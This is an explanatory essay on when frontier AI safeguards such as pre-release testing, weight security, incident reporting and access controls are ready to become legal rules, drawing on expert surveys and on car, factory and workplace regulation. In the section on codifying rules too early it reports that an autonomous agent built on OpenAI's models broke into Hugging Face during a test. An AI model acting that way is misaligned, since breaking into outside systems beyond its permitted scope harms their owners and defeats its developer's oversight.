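# When is a frontier AI safeguard ready to be required by law?

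## What does it mean to require an AI safeguard by a fixed rule?

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. What counts as frontier under that definition changes whenever the best models improve, which is awkward for lawmakers because a company needs to know before it starts training whether a law will apply. Legislators have mostly used a fixed number instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any further training after the original run. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. *From Principles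 to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk.

Illinois treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The act lists the ways this could happen. A model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user, which people in the field call loss of control. It remains uncertain how likely these events are and how soon they could happen, which is a large part of why the legal question is hard.

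A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to make severe harm from an AI model less likely or less serious. In a 2023 document, the UK government described nine groups of practices, from security controls to labelling AI-generated material. It presented them as options for companies and required none of them, and it warned that some might be technically infeasible or undesirable. Several legislatures have since begun making some of these practices legal duties, and each has had to decide how much detail to put in the law.

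### Rules and principles

A fixed rule specifies what a company must do, so an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the company behaved reasonably. A principle sets a goal and lets the company choose how to meet it, subject to review. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with speed limits, a standard example in the literature on regulation. "Do not drive faster than 70 miles an hour on a motorway" is a rule. Drivers know in advance what is legal, and a camera can show whether they complied. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. It allows for fog, ice and an empty road at dawn, which a fixed limit does not, but somebody has to decide case by case what was reasonable, and the driver may not find out until then.

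A rule requires policymakers to work out what good conduct is when they draft it, while a principle leaves that to the company when it acts. If policymakers get a rule wrong, the harm can still happen even when everyone complies perfectly. Under a principle, the regulator needs enough expertise to tell whether the company's judgement is sound or merely convenient. So a rule is hard to write when nobody yet knows what adequate behaviour looks like, and a principle is hard to enforce when the regulator knows much less than the firms it oversees. According to Schuett and colleagues, both conditions hold for frontier AI.

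They list further trade-offs between rules and principles. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies certainty, but they go out of date quickly as the field changes, and they reward box-ticking. The standard example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in the test but exceeded them on the road. Principles last longer and leave companies free to invent better protections, but they also let a firm that is willing to take large risks do less than it should. When something goes wrong, it can be unclear who was responsible for the bad choice.

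Most real requirements fall somewhere between a broad standard and a fixed rule, and the right degree of specificity can differ between requirements in the same law. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is close to a pure standard, while a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol step by step is close to a pure rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite mostly added specific rules about what a developer must publish, when it must publish it, and how fast it must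 report an incident. The largest developers still decide for themselves how to reduce the risks, and must explain their approach in public.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with high-level principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers meet them, and urgently build up regulatory expertise. They think the regime should probably become more rule-based over time. Their recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still young, that developers know best how to improve those practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's plan than at writing one. They accept that anyone who rejects those assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules. They also make an exception at the outset for requirements that governments could already write as rules.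 Whether a safeguard falls under that exception has to be decided separately for each one.

### Where a requirement lives

A requirement can appear in a statute, an agency regulation or a technical standard. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency regulation is a binding rule issued by an executive body, usually under powers that a statute gives it. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standard-setting body, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each level normally fills in detail that the one above leaves open, so a vague statute can be accompanied by a very precise standard.

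Standards are voluntary on their own, but the law can give them force. In the European Union, regulators presume that a company following a standard from an officially appointed body has met the legal requirement that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Illinois ties its law to standards more loosely, requiring the largest developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans, and outside auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The value of these requirements depends on the quality of the standards they refer to.

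The choice of level matters because mistakes are easier to correct at some levels than at others, and because expertise is unevenly spread. Legislatures are usually the slowest to amend their rules. Agencies may be quicker, depending on the country, and standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. One common arrangement is for the legislature to set the aim and an agency to set the details. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would work this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems. A safeguard might therefore be ready for a standard, or for a regulation that an agency can revise, some years before it is ready for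 a statute.

### Four layers of one requirement

Whether the law should require a safeguard is usually several questions at once. A requirement can have up to four layers, which specify that something be done, what it must cover, how it must be done, and what result is good enough. A duty that sounds simple can be easy to write at one layer and close to impossible at another.

At the first layer of a rule such as "test the model before release", the law requires only that a developer evaluate a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Schuett and colleagues give almost the same wording as an example of a possible rule. An inspector could check compliance by asking for a dated test report, but a developer could also comply with a weak test.

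The second layer fixes the coverage. It determines whether the tests must address biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, or all three. It also determines whether the duty applies again when the developer trains the model further after release or connects it to new tools, and whether it applies to a model that the company uses internally and never sells. A legislature can settle these points in words, and its answers need not depend on the details of any one test, but they do depend on a sound list of dangers.

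At the third layer the law would prescribe the method, and such a rule is much harder to draft. The result of a capability test depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. A tester who gives the model one attempt and no tools may find nothing where a more persistent tester finds a lot. The rule would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the skill of the testers and perhaps whether the company may do the testing itself.

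The fourth layer is the pass mark. A law could forbid releasing a model that scores above a set threshold, or forbid releasing it without extra protections. In 2023 the UK government urged companies to define such thresholds so specifically that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. In the same passage it conceded that any set of predefined tests was unlikely to detect every identified risk reliably enough, because the science of evaluation was so young.

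The Illinois act treats the layers very differently. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and when they release a new frontier model they will have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. These duties go a good way toward fixing the first layer, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk supplies much of the second. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its own capability thresholds, which leaves the third and fourth layers largely to the company. An independent auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The act therefore firmly requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but leaves most of the framework's contents to the company.

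A safeguard's readiness can therefore differ between layers, so its maturity, meaning how well it meets the five criteria set out below, has to be judged at a particular layer. Two experts who disagree about whether testing is "ready for law" may have different layers in mind.

### Codifying too early, codifying too late

A legislature that fixes a rule too early risks choosing the wrong one. The Kill Switch bill, for example, might well have missed the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As Broadband Breakfast describes the bill, it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and an incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming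 is attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

A premature rule can also do less visible damage. It can take engineers away from better protections and hold companies to an outdated method. It can also create false assurance, leading people to relax other precautions once a company has satisfied the rule. Repeal takes time, and by then firms may have built their compliance work around the old requirement. US nuclear regulators had a similar experience. Their detailed requirements proved burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and from the 1990s they moved toward looser ones.

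The opposite error is to wait for certainty and suffer the harm in the meantime. Congressman Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, argues that Congress is repeating the pattern it followed with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting (reported in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). His argument is especially strong for catastrophic risks, because the first documented harm could be the catastrophe itself. Also, if nobody has to report incidents, a later legislature will have less evidence for writing a good rule.

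Lawmakers who postpone a fixed rule can still impose a principle, give a regulator inspection powers or fund the missing research. These alternatives work best when companies' interests are close to the public's. When those interests diverge, Schuett and colleagues argue, a government should either prescribe specific conduct or closely monitor how companies apply the principle. Doubts about a safeguard can therefore favor a principle even when doubts about the company favor a rule.

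### Five criteria, four candidates

To decide between a rule and something looser, a lawmaker can ask how far each of these statements is true of a safeguard, at the layer the rule would fix:

1. Experts agree that developers should take the measure, in the form the rule would prescribe.
2. There is evidence that the measure works, meaning that it has protective value: when it is in place and functioning, it reduces the expected harm.
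3. The measure is low-regret: its cost stays small even if the risk or the safeguard turns out not to be as supposed.
4. Independent auditors with ordinary access would reliably reach the same verdict on compliance, a property called checkability.
5. The rule would still make sense for the next model generation, the successor family of models with different capabilities, training methods or ways of being deployed.

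Regulators in other fields have long applied their own tests before making a protection compulsory. Most of the five criteria have a counterpart among the questions that Schuett and colleagues put to policymakers. The criteria can conflict, since a measure that protects a great deal may be very hard to audit, and one that is easy to audit may protect nobody.

Four safeguards are the leading candidates, and all appeared in some form in the UK government's 2023 document. Weight security protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, against theft, leakage or tampering. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before it reaches users. Serious-incident reporting requires a developer to notify an authority when something has gone badly wrong. Access controls limit which users can use which capabilities, and on what conditions.

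### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that sits from January, while Republicans kept the White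 House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain for that reason. The main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reporting and independent audits, and its original version would also have barred states from adding their own duties in those areas. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. As of 26 November, Trahan had published a summary of the new version but not the bill text, and the Kill Switch bill was still in committee.

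## How have other fields decided that a protection was ready to be required?

Regulators of cars, factories and workplaces have argued for decades about when to require a protection, usually with more evidence than anyone has about AI. The five criteria draw on their legal tests and on Schuett and colleagues' framework for deciding how specific a requirement for frontier AI should be and who should write it.

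### A framework for frontier AI

Four of their questions limit how detailed a requirement can be. How well do people understand the risk, including how it leads to harm, and how much do experts agree about it? Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risk, and does that conduct vary between firms or change quickly? How important is legal certainty? How closely do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

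Lawmakers should ask four more questions to decide whether a legislature, an agency or a standards body should supply the detail. They should ask what each body knows, how easily it can update a requirement, whose interests it serves, and whether a higher body can oversee it. A safety regulator may care too little about lost innovation, and a standards body that industry dominates may care too little about harm to outsiders. An agency can oversee a standards body by, for instance, letting it write the details but keeping the power to decide whether following them satisfies the law. Expertise matters a lot in this choice. US nuclear regulators, who later retreated from detailed rules, at least began with more of it than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

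Schuett and colleagues then applied the questions to the nine practices in the UK government's 2023 document, treating each practice as if it were a legal duty.

| Practice | How specific a requirement could be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling (a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities) | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
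| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Rather abstract, even in voluntary standards | Methods are young, and the best ones differ between models |
| Model reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls, including for model weights | Middle of the range | Details are complex, but national security experts know a good deal |
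| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Established bug bounty programmes supply a model |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract, though access for outside researchers could be more specific | Experts disagree about priorities |
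| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques are likely to change |
| Data input controls and audits | Quite abstract | Nobody knows the full range of dangers in a dataset |

Incident reporting belongs under information-sharing and access controls under misuse prevention, so only reporting, of the four candidate safeguards, came out near the rule end. Schuett and colleagues describe the framework as coarse and say they are substantially uncertain about many of the placements. They based the placements on their own reasoned judgement and report no test of whether a second team would have reached the same ones.

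The overall recommendation to begin with principles rests on seven assumptions. Four have already come up: the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, developers are the best source of new practices, and regulators are better at judging a plan than writing one. The other three are that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The assumption about incentives can support either principles or rules, because a company that cuts corners can exploit a loose principle or a loophole in a rule. The assumption about legal uncertainty depends on frontier developers being few and rich.

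Of the five criteria, expert agreement falls under the question about understanding the risk, evidence under the one about conduct, and stability under the ones about change and updating. Checkability has a smaller role, as the part of legal certainty that concerns whether clear tests of compliance exist. The cost of a mistaken rule is considered only as the burden on firms if the risk proves smaller than expected. None of the five criteria covers incentives, because they depend on the company and would be the same whichever safeguard a lawmaker was considering.

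### Cars: practicable, needed and objective

In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards for new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, and the United States Code's *Standards* (2018) keeps the same three conditions. The first standard on protecting occupants, in February 1967, required manufacturers to install seat belts. Nobody objected, but too few people wore the belts, so the department turned to "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. These were airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and close around the passenger.

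The US Department of Transportation first proposed requiring airbags in July 1969, hoping to have them in new cars by January 1972. By the time the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reviewed the rule, the department had issued 24 official notices. According to the court's decision in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the agency wanted the judges to review little more than its procedure, but they refused. Because the vehicle safety act required standards to be practicable and objective, the agency had to defend the rule using the data it had considered, including data on whether compliance was technically feasible.

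The Sixth Circuit found enough evidence to require passive restraints, but it rejected the crash-test dummy. The rule limited the forces that a dummy could suffer in a crash, and the agency admitted that its specification was inadequate and that differences between dummies could jeopardise a result. It had even promised not to penalise a carmaker whose own test was sound if such differences could explain a failure in the government's test. In a later case brought by Ford, the court recalled that it had struck out the dummy provision because the device was not objective, and had asked for better specifications. A test of an AI model has a similar weakness if the verdict depends on who does the elicitation.

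The next obstacle was public resistance. As an interim option, the agency let manufacturers install seat belts with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most manufacturers chose it for the coming model year. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any standard that required or permitted it. Two years later Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, but he suspended the requirement because he expected public resistance, and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered a phase-in for the 1982 to 1984 model years. The agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

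In 1981, under a new administration, the agency withdrew the rule before it took effect. It had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them that way. The agency estimated that the rule would cost about $1 billion and said it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use. According to the appeals court, the rule needed a 13-point rise to justify its cost.

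In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court found that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily in withdrawing a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering a rule that required airbags alone, since it still regarded airbags as effective even if detachable automatic belts were not. By five votes to four, the justices also held that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but the agency objected that buyers of those cars were not typical and that the cars had interlocks, which prevented them from starting unless the belt was fastened. The majority accepted this as a fair reading of the surveys, but thought the agency had ignored inertia, since a driver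 who reattached an automatic belt once would be protected on every trip until someone detached it again.

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court also held that an agency must give more explanation for revoking a rule than for never adopting one, rejecting carmakers' argument that courts should treat the two alike. Serious uncertainty can be a reason not to issue a safety standard, or to revoke one, but the agency has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it should drop the rule before looking for more. The burden of justification therefore falls on whoever wants to remove an existing rule. This protects bad rules as well as good ones, which is a reason for care before writing the first version.

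Fourteen years after the first proposal, the law had still not required any carmaker to fit a passive restraint. According to a Justice Department brief, the rule that finally took hold let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, or develop something else. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that customers' preference for airbags then decided which option prevailed. Albaum worked for an insurer that supported airbag requirements and says he is not neutral, but he also reports that passenger airbags that met the standard began to injure and kill children and small adults. The standard had relied on a dummy the size of an average man, so it did not account for these passengers. In 1998 Congress ordered a new rule to reduce the danger, and the regulator added tests with dummies of other sizes.

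### Factories: "adequately demonstrated"

Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new industrial plants. It bases each limit on what a plant can achieve with the best system of emission reduction that the agency finds "adequately demonstrated", after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. With some exceptions, the EPA may not order a plant to install a particular device to meet the limit.

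In two 1973 cases, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on how much proof counts as a demonstration. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, it allowed the EPA to project from existing technology what future plants could do, so long as the projection was reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry. It still sent the cement standard back to the agency, because manufacturers had not received the EPA's test results in time to challenge them and the EPA had not properly answered criticism of its methods. In *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus*, the court described a demonstrated system as reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not exorbitantly costly. The limit could not be purely theoretical or experimental, but plants did not have to be meeting it routinely already.

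*National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980) later required the agency to show that plants could meet a limit across the range of conditions in the industry, not only at the sites it had tested. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) let the agency rely on improvements in design and operation if there was substantial evidence that they were feasible. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not treat a nationwide shift away from coal power as a "system" without clear authority from Congress.

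The burden therefore lies on the agency, which must produce its evidence and let the industry challenge it. The EPA still issued its first standards, for five kinds of plant, in December 1971, about a year after the act. It could move that fast because equipment for capturing dust and some gases had been running in factories for decades. The test would suit an AI safeguard that one developer already operates successfully, since the law does not require the whole industry to have adopted it first. The test would be harder to meet if the evidence were a company secret, or if it came from one company whose models and products differed from everyone else's.

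### Workplaces: "relevant good practice"

British law puts more of the burden on the employer. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret that phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may stop adding precautions only when the cost, time and trouble of another would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

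Arguing that calculation from scratch in every workplace would be slow, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, starts from "relevant good practice". This means risk-control standards that the HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when an employer applies them properly to a relevant case. The main sources are approved codes of practice and HSE guidance. Standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution and well-established industry practice can also count, but the HSE warns that a practice is not necessarily good just because everyone in the industry follows it.

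In a prosecution, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer who departs from an approved code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The regulator, the HSE, does not need to run a new trial of each precaution, because it can rely on experience and its own earlier judgement that the practice was adequate. There is no standard timetable. A practice may take decades to form and then gain practical force as soon as the HSE accepts it, without a new act of Parliament.

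Schuett and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, where developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. In a safety case, the company must give a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. However, the British approach depends on a regulator that can tell good practice from common practice, which is difficult when a few competing companies employ most of the experts.

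### Kaplow's argument about frequency

The legal economist Louis Kaplow offered a more general answer in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). By "standard" he means what others call a principle, not a technical standard. Officials must settle a rule's content in advance, which makes it more expensive to draft. A principle costs more each time someone applies it, because companies pay for advice about what it means and an official or a judge must then decide.

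A rule that costs *W* more to write than a principle and saves *s* each time somebody applies it is therefore worth writing if it will be applied more than *W*/*s* times. The cases also have to be similar, because if each needs its own provision, the drafting cost multiplies and each provision rarely applies.

On its face, the argument favors principles for frontier AI. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $10 million more to prepare than a principle and saves $100,000 per release. It would break even after 100 releases. Six developers that each released four major models a year would take just over four years to reach that number, and the method might be out of date long before then. Schuett and colleagues also report that the best way of eliciting capabilities can differ significantly from one model to the next, so the releases would not be very uniform either.

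The number of developers can be a poor guide to how often a rule would apply, because a few companies may make thousands of similar decisions a day about which users to admit. A rule about those decisions could soon save more work than it took to write. The saving per case may also be far larger than in the example if each dispute over a principle takes months of scarce expert time. Some parts of a requirement are also the same for everyone and easy to write. A duty to produce a dated test report, for instance, takes little work to draft, even if it applies only 24 times a year. Kaplow's argument is strongest against detailed rules on method, and much weaker against rules that only require something to be done.

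### What the older tests leave out

The three legal tests cover the five criteria unevenly.

| Criterion | US vehicle safety law | US Clean Air Act | UK relevant good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Not required, though the agency must consult and consider available data | Not required | Central, since the HSE starts from recognised practice |
| Evidence that it works | The standard must meet the need for safety | The system must be adequately demonstrated, but need not be in routine use | Indirect, through experience and the HSE's judgement |
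| Low regret | Partly: "practicable" brings in cost, but safety comes first | Partly: the EPA weighs cost, energy and side effects | Partly: employers may stop at gross disproportion |
| Checkability | Explicit: objective terms | Mostly implicit: numerical limits that inspectors can measure | Partial: inspectors have written guidance but must judge whether it fits |
| Stability | No condition; the agency can amend | No condition; review at least every eight years | No condition; the HSE can change what it accepts |

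None of the three requires stability before a rule is written. They rely on correcting the rule later, which was tolerable because the underlying problem changed slowly. A seat belt that worked in 1967 would still restrain a driver today, but a test designed for a chatbot may reveal little about a model that runs for days and uses other software on its own.

The three tests only partly cover low regret. They all consider cost, but mostly the cost of a protection that works as expected. In its 1981 decision on passive restraints, the agency came closest to considering what happens when a protection does not work as expected, because it weighed a cost of $1 billion against benefits that might be negligible. The older tests also considered whether people would tolerate the measure, which the five criteria do not list separately. Congress abolished the interlock within a year or so even though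 it was technically sound. For AI safeguards, public resistance should count among the downsides of a mistaken rule.

Only Britain formally starts from expert agreement. One reason to leave it out of American law is that the experts on car design largely worked for companies that opposed the airbag rule, and requiring consensus would have let those companies block it.

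## How much expert agreement is enough, and agreement on what?

British inspectors can start from good practice because the HSE has spent decades deciding which practices to recognise. No regulator has had that long with frontier AI, so the closest substitute is to ask experts directly. Two surveys, from 2023 and 2024, each asked them about a long list of safeguards.

### The 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 on what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the median respondent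 took 11 minutes. Most of the research team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and three of them later co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*.

On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Seven had 98% agreement, including those on dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming, audits by outsiders before release, and restrictions on how people can use a model. The least popular statement, that companies should notify one another before releasing a powerful model, had an average score of 0.4, slightly on the side of agreement.

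A different team might not have invited the same 92 people to the survey. The researchers chose people they regarded as leading experts, and concede that they probably favoured people they knew. They also looked mainly for a track record in AGI safety and governance, and suggest that a later survey should include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The 41 people who did not reply are a smaller problem. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported dangerous-capability evaluations, so even if all 41 had been opposed, 54% of those invited would have been in favour.

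The survey's wording matters more than its sample. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suspect that respondents agreed so readily partly because the statements were abstract. They call this "a feature, not a bug", since others can work out the details of whatever has broad support. *New Survey*, their summary of the results, prints the statements in full, including that companies should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Restrictions described as appropriate are hard to oppose. A fixed rule would have to replace each of these terms with something an inspector could check, and the survey did not ask what that should be.

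Two statements named specific frameworks as examples. One was that companies should comply with information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, and about one respondent in seven answered "I don't know". The other named two general frameworks for managing risk across an organisation, and a quarter answered "I don't know". The researchers think many respondents did not know the frameworks. That is plausible, and it would mean that some experts who supported a measure in general could not judge a concrete version of it.

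### The 2024 survey

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked whether safeguards would work, whereas the earlier survey asked whether companies should adopt them. The researchers invited 303 people and received 76 complete responses, mostly in August 2024. Respondents rated 27 measures against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could mark a measure "not feasible" if the science behind it was too immature, and they picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

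Incident reporting had the strongest support, with between 70% and 91% of respondents agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the harm. Risk assessments before release and third-party audits came next, and almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits in their top ten. The table compares the results for the four candidate safeguards.

| Safeguard | 2023: should companies do it? (average, −2 to 2) | 2024: would it reduce risk? (range over four harms) |
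|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protect against espionage 1.6; follow security standards 1.5; track all copies of the weights 1.3 | Mixed, varying with the harm |
| Pre-release testing | Evaluate dangerous capabilities 1.9; commission third-party audits 1.8 | Risk assessments 70–86%; third-party audits 62–87% |
| Serious-incident reporting | 1.7 | 70–91% |
| Access controls | Restrict who can use a model and how 1.8; screen customers 1.4 | Customer screening scored relatively low |

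Customer screening shows how much expert agreement depends on the question. In 2023, nobody disagreed that companies should screen customers before letting them use powerful models. In 2024, customer screening received more "not feasible" votes than any other measure, though from only 9% of respondents.

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This kept the focus on each measure's merits but left out much of what a lawmaker needs to know. Several respondents objected that effectiveness depended on those conditions. The researchers also did not consider cost, and they warn against treating agreement that a measure would reduce risk as support for adopting it.

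The response rate was 25%, less than half that of the earlier survey, and another 29 people started the questionnaire without finishing it. The two surveys also aren't fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers and at least three people appear on both public lists of participants. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it makes the second survey weaker confirmation of the first than it looks.

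### One safeguard, four layers

Experts can agree that a developer should do something without agreeing on how to do it or what result is good enough. Pre-release testing is a clear example because there is evidence at each of the four layers.

At the first layer, the bare duty to test for dangerous capabilities, the 2023 average was 1.9 and nobody disagreed.

Agreement was weaker on the second layer, coverage. The same respondents gave an average score of 1.1 to the idea that a company should treat a significant update to a released model like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. Seven of the 51 disagreed. The average was 1.0 for treating models a company uses only internally like those it releases. Both averages lean toward agreement, but a legislature drafting a testing rule would still face opposition over when the duty applies. Respondents in 2024 also doubted that assessments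 would work equally well for every danger. Several thought them better suited to concrete threats, such as biological weapons, than to gradual ones, such as damage to democracy.

Experts agree much less on method, the third layer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review by 29 researchers, found little consensus on the protocols and scope of outside evaluations, or on how companies should disclose and act on the results. One unresolved issue is how much access evaluators should have. Studies cited in the review found that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers tend to miss some of the risks. Letting them examine the training data or the model's inner workings would help, but developers worry that it could expose trade secrets or make theft easier.

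The fourth layer is the pass mark. Most frontier developers set capability thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies will withhold a model or stop developing it if it crosses one, while others will add stronger protections and can then release it. Companies also compare risk with different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model, a competitor's model and the world at some earlier date. If two companies test equally capable models and get identical scores, one could find no added risk compared with a rival's model already on sale, while the other finds a lot compared with the world before such systems existed. Each could defend its verdict, and the 98% who favour testing need not agree on which is right. If every company uses its rivals as the baseline, total risk can rise steadily without any single release looking dangerous.

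US aviation regulators have defined acceptable risk numerically. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI has no comparable number. The closest statement in the 2023 survey was about pausing development when a company finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Responses averaged 1.6, but the statement did not define that threshold. In a workshop that Uuk and colleagues held before their survey, one participant wrote that third-party audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that fail stay off the market. Someone who takes that view can support a duty to test and still expect little from it.

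### Disagreement and ignorance

Experts can fail to agree because they hold opposing views or because nobody knows the answer. A legislature can settle some disputes between opposing views by voting, but it can't use a vote to establish facts that nobody knows.

Ziosi and colleagues sorted 39 open problems in AI risk management by cause. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 19 a poor fit with established risk management, and 12 poor implementation despite apparent agreement. The implementation problems look like the best candidates for legislation, because companies are not doing what experts already think they should.

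The "lack of consensus" type is less useful to a lawmaker because it mixes disagreement with missing evidence. It includes the problem of judging how well safeguards work when companies have barely used them. That is mostly a lack of evidence, which a few years of operating data would do more to resolve than further debate. It also includes how much access outside evaluators should have, which is partly a conflict of interests, since developers want to protect their secrets and evaluators want to see more. A legislature could fund trials to address the first problem and could address much of the second by deciding who should bear the risk of a leak.

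The implementation type also has a weakness. Ziosi and colleagues put serious-incident reporting in this type, but note that there is no shared definition of a reportable incident. Experts therefore agree that companies should report serious incidents but not on which incidents qualify, which is a gap at the coverage layer.

The review warns that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have not explored it well enough to identify them, so the counts do not measure maturity. The review also excludes security, so it offers no evidence about the security of model weights.

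Part of the disagreement about pass marks is political. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk the public should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure, and manufacturers have to meet it.

### Whose agreement?

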